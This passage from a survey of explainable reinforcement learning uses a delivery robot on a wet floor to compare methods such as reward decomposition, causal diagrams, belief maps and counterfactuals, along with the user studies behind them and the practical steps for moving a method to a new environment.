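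The 25 long trips on dry days suggest that a predicate is missing, perhaps one for a low battery. But each added predicate would double the number of possible combinations. The graph would soon be as hard to read as a large tree, and each number would be based on fewer recorded cases. Some of the numbers are already imprecise. For example, three slips in 15 trips are compatible with a true risk between about 4% and 48%.

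Software can write predicates automatically, but Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that these may need explaining too, such as a "sugar_high" label that depends on an arbitrary threshold. CAPS, a method in Saulières's survey, automatically groups similar states and then describes each group in a sentence. Whether people or software write the predicates, the counts show only what tends to occur together, so they cannot show whether an agent is responding to a wet floor or to the cleaner's trolley that always stands beside it.

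### Adding intentions to the graph

These answers cover only the robot's next step, not its purpose, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add intentions. A person lists goals the agent might have, called desires, such as delivering soup. The method uses the graph to calculate a number for the agent's intention to fulfil each desire at any moment. With these numbers it can answer "What do you want to do now?", "How do you plan to do it?" and "Why would you take this action?" The robot might answer that it intends to deliver the parcel, that it will go down the long corridor and take the lift, and that the short corridor would make a fall more likely and so put the delivery at risk.

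Users can also check their own list of desires. If the agent often behaves in ways that fit none of the desires, users can examine the states where this happens and propose another desire, or conclude that the agent is behaving irrationally. A setting called commitment lets users balance the reliability of the explanations against the interpretability of the agent's behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect these two aims to conflict, because the most reliable account of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, which few people could use.

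They concede that attributing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous, but consider it practical because people do it constantly. A number for each intention is better than a guess from a few encounters in the corridor. However, the method can only provide evidence for desires that somebody has listed, and recordings from wet floors would fit "avoid leaving wheel marks" as well as "avoid slipping".

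## Building the explanation into the agent's training

Because the supplier's engineer controls the training, he can also use a model-specific method to find out whether the robot is avoiding slips or wheel marks. Such a method can record details during training that a single Q-value leaves out, such as which kinds of reward an action brings or which states it leads to. However, someone has to decide before training which details to record, and will usually have to retrain the agent if that choice was wrong.

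### Splitting the reward into named parts

With reward decomposition, the robot learns separate Q-values for deliveries, time and slips, and their sum is the ordinary Q-value. At the wet fork, the values are:

| | Delivery | Time | Slipping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long corridor | 10 | −3 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| Short corridor | 10 | −1 | −4 | 5.0 |
| Difference | 0 | −2 | +3.5 | +1.5 |

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues call the bottom row a *reward difference explanation* in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. Both routes end in a delivery, so the delivery column doesn't affect the choice. The long route loses 2 more points for time but 3.5 fewer for expected slips, so the lower risk of slipping alone outweighs the lost time.

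Three columns are easy to read, but an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 has more than ten reward types. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore shorten the row to a *minimal sufficient explanation*:

1. Add up the disadvantages of the chosen action. Here the total is 2, all of it lost time.
2. List its advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds that total. Slipping alone gives 3.5, so the list stops there.
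3. Add the fewest disadvantages that show why every listed advantage was needed. Here that is the lost time, since without it the robot would have needed no advantage at all.

If the long corridor had scored 4 points worse on time and 1 point better on wheel wear, its advantage on slipping alone would not have outweighed the extra time, and the explanation would have had to name both advantages.

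Feature attribution explains the same decision differently. The Shapley values credited the wet floor and the low battery, while the table shows what the robot expected to gain or lose. If the designers had penalised slips and wheel marks separately, the table would also show which of the two determined the robot's choice. But the table doesn't include the floor, so a resident who hears "less risk of slipping" may still ask why the short corridor was risky. It also leaves out the battery, because the designers attached no reward to it. Using both methods would serve her best, because she would learn that the floor was wet and that the robot expected to lose more reward from a slip than from the delay.

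The numbers in the table are the robot's own estimates. If the penalty for a slip is 20 points and we ignore discounting, an expected loss of 4 points means that the robot estimates a slip on a fifth of its trips through the wet corridor. This agrees with the recordings, in which it slipped on three of 15 trips. If it had estimated a slip on half of its trips, the table would still explain its choice correctly, but the engineer would know from the recordings that the robot had learned something false.

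### Learning the parts together

A method called HRA trains each part as if it were a separate agent. Each part's Q-value is then calculated as if the robot will choose all its later actions to suit that part alone. Once the robot is in the wet corridor, the Q-value for time is based on driving straight through, while the Q-value for slipping is based on backing out at once. Adding them gives the value of arriving quickly and never slipping, which makes the wet corridor look better than it is.

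Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. The HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept moving into a wall until the game ended. Its separate Q-values showed that the gold values were higher for every move except taking the treasure, because taking it would have ended the game and the other moves left gold to collect afterwards. The treasure values for those other moves still included the reward for reaching the treasure.

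Their own version, drQ, first finds the action a⁺ that has the highest total Q-value in the new state s′, and then updates every part c as if the agent will take that action:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

They proved that each part converges to its correct value when the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. In the small grid, where they could calculate the correct values, a simple neural network version's error fell almost to zero, while HRA's stayed large.

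A third algorithm, drSARSA, was about as accurate there, but the values it learns reflect the agent's behavior during training, when the agent sometimes acts at random. The robot's value for passing a staircase would include the danger of randomly driving down it, which the robot wouldn't do once trained.

Splitting the reward also revealed errors that were not visible in the total. In a moon-landing exercise, the designers had added small rewards for slowing down and approaching the pad, to guide learning. These small rewards determined nearly all the agent's decisions, while the rewards for landing safely and not crashing had hardly any influence. Another agent had large positive values for penalties, which can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this error to the software that adjusts the network's weights.

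Only a specialist would look for faults like these, and the case studies were chosen for specialists. Milani and colleagues cite a study in which reward-based explanations seemed to help lay people, but think further steps are needed to give people something they can act on. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) still describes reward decomposition as promising. It is less positive about a related method that colours a map by the Q-values for each subtask, because the maps are hard to interpret and nobody has tested them on end users.

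Two developments make the method easier to use. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended it to many actor-critic agents, so it no longer requires an agent that picks actions by their Q-values. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the code of the reward function and a short description of the system, and the model returns new code that splits the reward into a list of named parts. An engineer can easily check that the parts add up to the original reward, but it is harder to check that the names are fair, since a part called "safety" might contain only the penalty for scratching the robot.

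### Following causes to the reward

The resident may find "less risk of slipping" too abstract and want to know what taking the long corridor was supposed to achieve. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) answer such questions in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* with an action influence model, a hand-drawn diagram in which each arrow is labelled with the action that causes the effect. In their StarCraft II diagram, building supply depots increases the number of depots, training marines, which requires depots and barracks, increases the number of allied units, and attacking with those units destroys enemy units and buildings, which earns the reward.

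During training, each recorded step updates only the diagram's equations for the action the agent took. To answer a why-question, the software follows the arrows from the action to the reward, but reports only the first and last links because the whole chain could overwhelm a listener. For a why-not question, it estimates the conditions under which the other action would have been better, and mentions only what differs. In one example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and the software estimates that barracks would make sense with three. It answers that the agent needs more depots because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

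Madumal and colleagues tested this on 120 people in four groups. One group saw only clips of the agent playing, and another also saw which variables each action was likely to increase. The third received causal explanations, and the fourth a more detailed version of them. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each, earning two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". The causal group averaged 10.9 points out of 16, significantly more than the group that saw the variables (9.0) and the group without explanations (8.5). The averages barely changed when "I don't know" earned no points, so few people can have chosen it. The scores therefore correspond to about 68% correct answers with causal explanations and 53% with none. The group given the detailed version averaged 10.2, which was not significantly better than the group without explanations.

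People also rated the causal explanations as more complete, more sufficient in detail and more satisfying than the explanations based on variables, but they did not feel they understood the agent significantly better. None of the four measures of trust improved significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player. If the agent was not trustworthy, the result would be a good sign, because an explanation should not make people trust a weak agent.

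*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the equations describe how the environment responds to actions, so they explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. A robot could take the long corridor out of habit and still be given a good causal justification. The study could not reveal this weakness. The equations were also uneven at predicting the agent's actions. In their simplest form, they were right 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% to 84% of the time in five standard exercises.

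The distal version adds a small decision tree trained to imitate the agent. An explanation mentions a variable only if the tree uses it for the decision and the diagram links it to the action. The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the equations did in all six tasks. The distal version also adds a *distal action*, a later action that the present one makes possible. The idea came from 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about StarCraft II agents, in which references to future actions were the third most common element. An explanation from the older model would be that the agent trains marines to have more units. The distal version would add that this will enable the agent to attack. The robot could tell the resident that it was taking the long corridor so that it could use the lift at the end.

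In a second study, 90 people saw three StarCraft II scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation. People did better with distal explanations than with none in every scenario, but significantly better than with the older causal explanations in only one. In that scenario, the participant and the agent had to build something together, and 81% of answers were correct with distal explanations, compared with 50% with causal explanations and 46% with none. Participants had to say what they would do next to help the agent, so it was especially useful to know which action the agent was preparing for. The causal explanations did less well than in the first study. They were significantly better than no explanation in only one scenario, and by only one of two statistical tests.

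The researchers behind the distal version hope that software will eventually work out the diagram during training.

### Recording what the agent expects to happen

Among methods that explain an action by its expected outcomes, Saulières counts 16 works that describe future states and 10 that describe future rewards. Describing future states suits the way people talk, since about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions, according to a psychologist's estimate cited in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020). The paper also proves that, when several policies are equally good, no one can tell from a finished agent's Q-values which future it expects.

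In their example, an agent moves up or down at a junction and then moves up or down again. Rewards are not discounted, and the first move gives no reward.

| First move | Second move | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 2 |
| Up | Down | 1 |
| Down | Up | 1 |
| Down | Down | 2 |

The best plan on either branch earns 2, so both first moves have a Q-value of 2. One agent may take the upper branch and another the lower, but the junction has a value of 2 for both. Similarly, a Q-value of 6.5 for the long corridor does not show whether the robot would then take the lift or an equally good ramp.

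Yau and colleagues solve this with the belief map, written H. For each state and action, the map lists how often the agent expects to meet every other combination of state and action afterwards, with later visits discounted. The update copies the one for Q-learning:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1₍s,a₎ + γ H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a)]

The term 1₍s,a₎ replaces the reward r. It puts a 1 in the entry for the state and action the agent has just experienced and a 0 everywhere else. The action a⁺ is again the one with the highest Q-value in the new state. After training in the example, the map for moving up at the junction has a 1 for that move, a 1 for moving up again and zeros elsewhere. The map for moving down has its two 1s on the lower branch. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives 0 + 2 = 2 in both cases, so the maps agree with the Q-values and still show two different futures.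 Yau and colleagues proved that this agreement holds at every step of training for a table that starts with all values at zero.

They conclude that no post-hoc method can produce explanations of this kind, which is more than the example supports. The example shows that the value of a state is not enough to recover the expected future. It doesn't rule out feature attribution, which concerns the agent's present readings, or reading plans from a network's internals, as researchers did with the Sokoban network. Researchers can also still run the agent in a simulator and watch where it goes, because the simulator supplies the missing information about the environment.

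However, a simulation shows what will happen when the agent acts, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. Yau and colleagues show this with blackjack, where a player draws cards and loses by going over 21. They trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded hands. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early because, as its belief map showed, it gave too much weight to going over 21. A simulation deals cards with the true odds, so it cannot show this mistaken expectation. Similarly, if the robot had trained on unusually slippery floors, a simulation of the real building would make its detours look pointless, while a belief map would show that it expected to fall.

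In the taxi exercise, comparing the maps for the best and second-best actions revealed two different routes that were equally good. This is the situation the theorem describes, and it arose without being set up. In another state, the comparison showed that the second-best action would leave the taxi stuck in place.

The main drawback of belief maps is their size. The taxi exercise has 500 states and six actions, so its Q-values fill a table of 3,000 numbers, but a full set of belief maps has nine million. A neural network can learn an approximation, but without the guarantee. Yau and colleagues suggest recording concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of states. For the robot, a map of "slipped", "in the lift" and "parcel delivered" would be small, and the resident could read it. Yau and colleagues did not test the maps on people, and hoped mainly to help specialists find faults.

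A belief map also adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show when each will occur. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* keeps the timing by forecasting outcomes for every step. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* estimates when the agent expects a reward, how large it will be and how confident the agent is of receiving it. This method works on already trained Atari agents after efficient retraining that hardly affects how well they play, so a company may not have to train an agent from scratch to get such explanations. But retraining could also correct a mistaken expectation like the blackjack agent's, and the explanation would then describe the retrained agent better than the original.

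### Measuring the pull of each reward

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to explain an agent's choices to people without technical training. The method trains several *influence predictors* alongside the agent, one for each source of reward. Each predictor is trained only on the size of the rewards from its source, not on whether they are positive or negative, so it learns how strongly that source affects each state. The predictors don't affect the agent's training. When a user asks why the agent didn't do something else, the software simulates both the agent's route and the user's alternative, then compares the average influences along the two. A template then produces a sentence such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer."

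In the first experiment, the predictors learned in much the same way as HRA. Each predictor estimates future reward as if the agent will head for that predictor's source of reward, even if the source is a staircase. The estimate therefore measures how close the danger is, not how likely this agent is to meet it. The predictors also discounted future rewards much more heavily than the agent did, with a discount factor of 0.5 rather than 0.99. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value for the agent but only about a thousandth for the predictors.

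This may be why they matched the agent only moderately well. Combined, they picked the agent's action 72% of the time, and over 90% of the time in states where an influence was very strong. Another test used a richer game similar to Minecraft and 15 predictors trained in a different way. Their combined values came within about 3% of the agent's own on average, but the test covered nine runs of one agent on one map and didn't compare actions.

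For the user study, 81 people predicted whether an agent on a small grid would go up or down. Whichever route a person chose in the first round, the researchers made an object on that route the dangerous one, so everyone started with a mistake to correct. One group then saw Experiential Explanations, another a heatmap of the agent's values, another the average Q-value of each route, and the last only the right answer, with no explanation. In the next two rounds, 18 of the 21 people with Experiential Explanations got both predictions right, compared with 14 of 21 with Q-values, 12 of 19 with heatmaps and 11 of 20 with no explanation. Only the difference between Experiential Explanations and no explanation was significant. People found Experiential Explanations easier to understand than the heatmaps or the Q-values, and rated them highest on everything except trust.

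The comparison favoured Experiential Explanations in that only they named the dangerous object, for example the blue obstacles. Knowing which object to avoid was most of what people needed for the task, so a handwritten note saying "the agent avoids blue" might have worked just as well. The study is good evidence that lay people can use a sentence about danger more easily than a table of values, but weaker evidence that the influence predictors are the best source for that sentence.

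### Showing the world the agent expected

An agent that has learned a model of its environment can explain its choices with a picture instead of a sentence. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) started with DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action. They added a reverse model, trained on the same experience played backwards, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action that led to it. If the resident says that the robot should have taken the short corridor, the forward model predicts where that would have led. The reverse model then works back from there to a state in which the robot would have taken the corridor. The resident might see this state as a picture of the same fork with a dry floor.

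The generated picture is a counterfactual state, like those that GANterfactual-RL generates, but it comes from what the agent learned about its environment. Neither procedure includes running the policy on the generated picture to check which action it would choose. Here the agent probably would take the action, because the reverse model learned from steps in which the agent took it.

Singh and colleagues showed 70 people videos of a simulated robot failing to make coffee properly, with four still images for each. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed an object from the kitchen, moved it or blocked the way to it. For 37 of the participants, each image came with a picture of what the agent had expected. All participants then chose from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it. Those with the pictures were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the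 others. The gap was large in every scenario, though both groups struggled to identify the removal of a non-essential object (27% and 3% correct). People with the pictures were also more satisfied and reported less mental effort, and they took about as long as the others.

This is the largest gain in these studies, but the task suited the method unusually well. The researchers overfitted the agents, training each in a kitchen that never changed, so that any change would disrupt their behavior. The expected state for such an agent is roughly the kitchen it trained in, so participants could find the fault by comparing two pictures. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped just as much, but no group received one. An agent trained in many different kitchens would have no single expected arrangement.

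Participants who saw the pictures also trusted the agent more, unlike those in the StarCraft II study. The agent had just failed in all four scenarios, so the extra trust is not clearly a benefit. Participants may have trusted it more because they now knew when it would fail, which would be reasonable, or only because they had seen an explanation.

### Making the policy itself readable

Some designers make the policy itself readable instead of recording extra information alongside it. PIRL searches for a short program that behaves like a trained network, but a person must first sketch the program's general form. Puiutta and Veith report that, in a racing simulator, PIRL's programs drove slower laps than the network but steered more smoothly, coped better with noisy or blocked sensors and did better on unfamiliar tracks. PIRL's developers tested it only with named quantities as inputs, not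 camera images, and policies that always take the same action in the same state. Heuillet and colleagues note that attention weights still need an expert to interpret them.

Another design that Puiutta and Veith describe is closer to ordinary language. The agent learns skills that are each named with a human instruction, such as "stack blue", and combines simpler skills it already has to perform complex tasks. A delivery robot built this way could always tell the resident which instruction it was following, such as "find the lift", but she would still have to ask why it had chosen the lift at the end of the long corridor.

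## Moving a method to a new environment

A method that works with any policy may still need a lot of rebuilding before it can explain an agent in a different environment. The best-documented example is a bike-sharing system, where Gajcin and colleagues tried their library of "completely model-agnostic" methods: GANterfactual-RL and three versions of RACCER.

### The bike-sharing case

CitiBikes simulates a bike-sharing scheme like New York City's. It has five stations, of which two tend to fill up and two tend to run out. At each step, the agent receives 38 readings, such as the number of bikes at each station, the weather and whether it is a holiday. It then decides which station to take bikes from, where to send them and how many to move, up to ten. Shortages reduce its reward far more than moving bikes does.

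Gajcin and colleagues made three changes to the simulation:

- **Observations.** They wrote a function that prepares the 38 readings in the same way during training and explanation. Otherwise, a method might show the agent readings in a format it had never met, and its response would be no evidence of how it normally decides.
- **Actions.** They fixed the format of an action as three numbers, for the two stations and the number of bikes.
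- **Setting the state.** They added a function that puts the simulation into any chosen state. RACCER needs this because it tries different actions from the same moment, whereas a simulation normally only runs forward from the start.

They also had to rewrite GANterfactual-RL because it could handle only images. They wrote three rules for this environment to check whether the counterfactual states were possible. One rule is that a station can't hold more bikes than its capacity.

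RACCER also depended partly on the agent. It used Q-values to check whether the agent was likely to follow the path to a counterfactual state, although Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) described it as fully model-agnostic. The bike agent, however, learned with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The library handles such differences with wrappers, pieces of code that translate between a particular type of agent and the explanation methods.

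The researchers tested the methods on 100 states:

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER, tree search | RACCER, changed future | RACCER, changed past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training beforehand | About 16 hours | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under a millisecond | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Readings changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Counterfactuals that obeyed the three rules | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

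Every method found a counterfactual for 99% of the states, but the test was lenient because any change of action counted as a success. The agent had about 250 actions to choose from, so a state in which it moved six bikes instead of seven would have counted. In two earlier grid worlds, RACCER had to find a state that led to a particular action, and it succeeded in only 75% and 81% of cases. Most of those failures involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take.

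The explanations may also be too complicated for lay people. Even the version that changed the fewest readings altered about 12 of the 38, and GANterfactual-RL altered about 26. A lay person would learn little from being told that the agent would have acted differently if 12 readings had been different. Gajcin and colleagues did not test the explanations on users, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

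To use RACCER, the delivery company would need a simulator that it could set to a state such as "at the fork, short corridor wet, battery at 40%", because it can't reset the real building like that. The engineer would have to match the format of the robot's sensor readings exactly, since a distance in centimetres would mislead a policy trained on metres. If the timings were similar, the resident would wait at least half a minute for an answer.

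GANterfactual-RL could produce an explanation immediately, but someone would have to write rules to filter out impossible situations. The company would also have to retrain the generator after each update to the robot, which RACCER doesn't require.

Although GANterfactual-RL accepts any policy, it also works less well on some agents than on others. When Gajcin and Dusparic applied it to the two grid worlds, its counterfactuals produced the intended action in 58% and 46% of cases, which is within or close to its range on Atari games. With agents that had trained for only a tenth of the time, it succeeded in 55% and 20% of cases. They had expected a decline because a partly trained agent acts partly at random, which leaves the generator less of a pattern to learn. GANterfactual-RL was designed for images, which these tasks lacked, and Gajcin and Dusparic were comparing it with their own method,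 so the test may have been unfavourable to it.

### The parts people make by hand

Many other methods also need parts that someone has to make or adapt for each environment:

| Part | What it might be for the robot | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates | "The floor is wet", "at the fork" | Policy graphs, logic rules, ASQ-IT |
| Causal graph | Wet floor → slip → failed delivery | Action influence models |
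| Reward types | Delivery, time, slipping | Reward decomposition, influence predictors |
| Object detector | Software that finds puddles and doors in camera images | Surrogate trees that refer to objects in a picture |
| Sentence templates | "I avoided the … because …" | Experiential Explanations |
| Image generator | A network that redraws the corridor with a dry floor | GANterfactual-RL |
| List of possible goals | "Deliver the parcel", "protect the floor" | Intention-aware policy graphs |
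| Resettable simulator | A copy of the building that can start from any situation | RACCER |

Saulières also describes a surrogate tree for games that needs software to find sprites, the small pictures of characters and objects that make up the screen. Another of Saulières's examples, MARLeME, a library for explaining groups of agents, needs someone to specify the arguments for the possible actions, how much each one counts and which ones conflict.

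Preparing the data to train an image generator takes work. Huber and colleagues made the agent act at random a fifth of the time so that their recordings covered more situations. They then removed duplicates and balanced the number of examples for each action. When they skipped these steps for one Pac-Man agent, the share of pictures that led the agent to choose the intended action fell from 59% to 45%.

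Some handmade parts can be reused in a similar environment. Veronese and colleagues wrote predicates for a simulated warehouse that describe what a robot is carrying and the direction and distance of shelves, other robots and delivery points. They fitted rules to robots in a warehouse with 32 shelves, then tested the same rules in harder versions, including one with 80 shelves. The predicates still applied, but the rules generally matched the robots' behaviour less well, especially in the larger warehouses. The rules for loading a shelf transferred best, probably because loading has one clear purpose, whereas a robot can make three left turns instead of a right turn. Even in the original warehouse, the activation rate for the full set of rules was only about 30%.

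The delivery company could therefore probably keep the predicate "the floor is wet" for a second building, but it should refit the rules. For a contest between agents in an open square, Veronese and colleagues had to write new predicates and convert the agents' coordinates into whole numbers.

### Learning the causal graph from recordings

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) automates one of these tasks, drawing the causal graph. The software takes recordings of a trained agent, described by a list of features. For every pair of features, it fits a statistical model that uses the value of one to predict the change in the other, accounting for the remaining features. It then estimates the effect of raising the first feature by a fixed amount in each recorded situation. If at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign, it draws an arrow between the two features.

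In MicroRTS, a small strategy game, the software drew an arrow from the number of barracks to the number of light fighting units, which barracks produce. It can also draw a graph for a single moment, with a number on each arrow that gives the strength of the effect. Unlike the arrows in an action influence model, these don't stand for actions. Zhang and colleagues left actions out because a player in a strategy game controls many units at once, so it makes little sense to assign each effect to one action.

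The graphs were tested on how well they predicted the agent's actions in four environments. In a reduced version of MicroRTS, they were right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for a decision tree and 75% for a linear formula. The graphs also did best in a two-player version of Pong and a moon-landing exercise, but the decision tree did better for an agent that balances a pole (94% against 91%). The test included only situations in which the graph contained a cause for the action, so these figures don't measure how well the graphs would predict all of an agent's decisions.

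Eight experienced players of strategy games predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS. All eight were right when they could see the graph for that moment. Only four were right when they had SHAP values instead, even though in that case they could also look back at earlier states. These results are encouraging, but the sample is very small, and Zhang and colleagues call them exploratory. Lay people might find the graphs difficult, since one of these players needed help with two arrows that ran in opposite directions between the same pair of units.

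The method still relies on experts to choose the features, which in MicroRTS were the numbers of each type of unit. It also assumes that they have included everything relevant, so it could still wrongly attribute a detour to the cleaner's trolley if nobody had listed the wet floor. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour that don't recover its internal reasoning.

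### Changing the task until the agent does what people expect

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for explaining why an agent did not act as a person expected. The software changes the formal description of the task, retrains the agent and checks whether it now behaves as expected. If it does, the change serves as the explanation.

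In one example, a passenger expects a taxi to come straight to her, but it drives to a fuel station first. The software lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but it still goes to the fuel station. The software then removes the need for fuel, and the retrained taxi goes straight to the passenger, so she had probably not realised that the taxi needed fuel.

The software looks for the smallest set of changes that makes the agent act as expected in every state the expectation covers. It can ignore a feature, drop a condition for an action, or assume that an action always has its most likely result. The search can be slow because each combination of changes may require retraining, and ten possible changes, used up to three at a time, give 175 combinations. Finkelstein and colleagues save time by starting from the policy the agent has already learned and by testing several changes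 together. If a group of changes makes no difference, the software doesn't test its members separately. In one puzzle, the basic search took more than seven times as long as the fastest version. That version sometimes failed where the basic search succeeded, but it still succeeded 84% of the time in its worst single-agent environment.

The resident expected the robot to take the short corridor, which is easy to state. Someone would then have to describe the building formally, including the conditions in which the robot can slip. If the robot took the short corridor after being retrained without the risk of slipping, that risk would be the explanation. Only the supplier could do this, because retraining requires the training algorithm.

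Retraining could also produce a false explanation. Suppose the original robot had learned by chance to avoid shiny floors. A retrained robot might lose that habit for reasons unrelated to the changed rule, and the explanation would wrongly attribute the difference to the rule. The changes must also make sense to the person who hears about them. Finkelstein and colleagues didn't test whether they do, because planning software produced the expectations in their experiments and they left the wording of explanations to later work.

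### Letting a model supply the vocabulary

Both approaches need someone to describe the environment in meaningful terms. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents iTRACE, a method that uses AI models that can interpret both images and text to do this instead. One model receives a short description of the task and some example pictures, and lists the features that matter. For a skiing game, these include the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree. Another model writes code to extract the features from pictures that separate software has divided into objects. This code is too slow to use in training, so a small network is trained to imitate its output and runs about 20,000 times faster. A readable decision tree then learns to play using these features.

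iTRACE's tree performed almost as well as an ordinary network in all three test environments, but people still had to describe each task and adapt some of the code. The method also depends on software that can separate the objects in a picture. The models it used date from 2024, so newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. iTRACE trains a new agent, so it can't explain the company's existing robot.

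Its way of finding features could still help with other methods. Research on robot planning has produced similar tools. *Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language* (2025) shows that a language model can propose predicates for a task from a list of objects and a demonstration described in words. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), a vision-language model labels each predicate "true", "false" or "unknown" from an image, and the software treats "unknown" as false. That would be risky for the robot. If a floor were in deep shadow and the model labeled "wet" as "unknown", the floor would count as dry, and a policy graph would record a sensible detour as one around a dry corridor.

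### How widely researchers have tested these methods

The table counts the environments in which researchers tested six of these methods:

| Method | Environments | Games, grid worlds or puzzles | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 5 | 4 | Bike sharing |
| RACCER | 3 | 2 | Bike sharing |
| Logic rules (Veronese and colleagues) | 3 | 2 | Road junction |
| CausalXRL | 4 | 2 | Pole balancing, moon landing |
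| Model transforms (Finkelstein and colleagues) | 12 | 12 | None |
| iTRACE | 3 | 2 | Motorway driving |

Some environments appear in more than one row. There are 26 different environments, all of them simulations, and 21 are games, grid worlds or puzzles.

The method tested in the most environments is not necessarily the easiest to move to a new one. Finkelstein and colleagues used 12 environments, but seven came from one collection that describes every task in the same formal language, so the hardest part of moving between those seven was already done. The bike-sharing study is more informative because the researchers adapted methods used on pictures and small grids to work on a list of 38 readings, and described what they had to change. They didn't report how long the changes took, which a company would need to know before choosing a method.

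None of the six methods is strictly environment-independent. CausalXRL comes closest when the environment's variables are few and readable, as in pole balancing, which has only four. A robot that works from camera images is much further from meeting these conditions. The evidence suggests that researchers can reuse much of a method's software if they rebuild the vocabulary and the connection to the environment.

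### A checklist for moving a method

1. **List what the method needs.** Check whether it uses Q-values, action probabilities, recordings, a simulator or retraining, and whether the supplier will provide them.
2. **Check the input format.** Replay some recorded situations through the explanation software and confirm that the agent chooses the same actions as before.
3. **Check the simulator.** Set it to a recorded situation, let the agent act and compare what follows with the recording. Where chance plays a part, repeat this many times.
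4. **Assign the handwork.** Decide who will write the predicates, reward types, templates and rules for impossible situations. Remove predicates that make no difference. Veronese and colleagues found these by scrambling one predicate at a time and checking how much worse the rules matched the agent.
5. **Start with a known answer.** Program a simple robot to avoid wet floors, and see whether the method identifies the wet floor as the reason.
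6. **Measure fidelity again for each kind of situation.** A good score in the old building may not carry over.
7. **Time the explanations.** An engineer may accept a wait of three minutes, but a resident at her door probably won't.
8. **Change something small.** Block a corridor or install an update, and see whether the explanation still helps people reason about the robot. The rating scale in *ORCAID* (2026) gives five points for transferability if an explanation can cope with changes to both the policy and the environment, three if it can cope with only one of them, and one if it fits only the original case.

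## Putting the explanation into words for a lay reader

Many of the methods described so far produce output the resident can't use, such as a Shapley share of 0.5 or a path through a decision tree. Someone has to turn that output into a sentence, and this step can introduce errors even when the analysis is right.

### Translating states and outcomes

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, add two translators to an agent. The first is a set of classifiers, each of which checks whether one predicate is true of a state, such as "next to a trap". The second estimates how likely an action is to lead to certain outcomes, such as "reaches the goal", and the designer marks each outcome as good or bad. The agent itself still learns from its original features and rewards, so the translation doesn't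 change its behaviour.

To explain a choice, the software simulates the agent's next steps, puts each one into words and collects the results. If the user asks why the agent didn't take another route, the software builds a second policy by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user named. The bonus shrinks with distance from the present state, so the simulated agent follows the user's suggestion at first and then returns to its original policy. The explanation lists the results that occur on one route but not the other.

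For the robot, the two lists might be:

- **Long corridor:** dry floor, lift, late arrival, parcel delivered
- **Short corridor:** wet floor, slip, parcel delivered

Removing everything on the second list from the first leaves "dry floor, lift, late arrival". The resident would hear about the main drawback of the robot's choice, the late arrival, but not the slip it avoided. To mention the slip, the software also has to report what is on the second list but not the first, which the method allows.

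The explanation could still leave out the slip, because the simplest form of the method simulates only the most likely course of events. The robot slipped on three of its 15 trips through the wet corridor, so its most likely trip contains no slip. To include the slip, the designer would have to use the more elaborate version, which tracks several possible futures and their probabilities.

van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for an agent in a small grid and asked which helped them more. People tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The grid was so simple that the best next move was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of single actions seem pointless. The survey also didn't test whether anyone understood the agent better.

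### Filling in a template

The simplest way to turn such lists into sentences is a template, a fixed text with gaps. One of the templates in the 2018 paper has gaps for the agent's most common action, the situations it will meet, and the good and bad outcomes. For the robot, the completed template might read, "For the next 40 actions I will mostly drive forward. I will come across dry floors and a lift. This will get the parcel delivered but also make me late."

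All of this is true, but the text leaves out the turn at the fork because the robot mostly drives forward in either corridor. Another template in the paper, for less common actions, would include the turn. However, someone has to foresee each kind of question, and the resident may ask one that no template covers, such as whether the parcel will arrive before she leaves for work.

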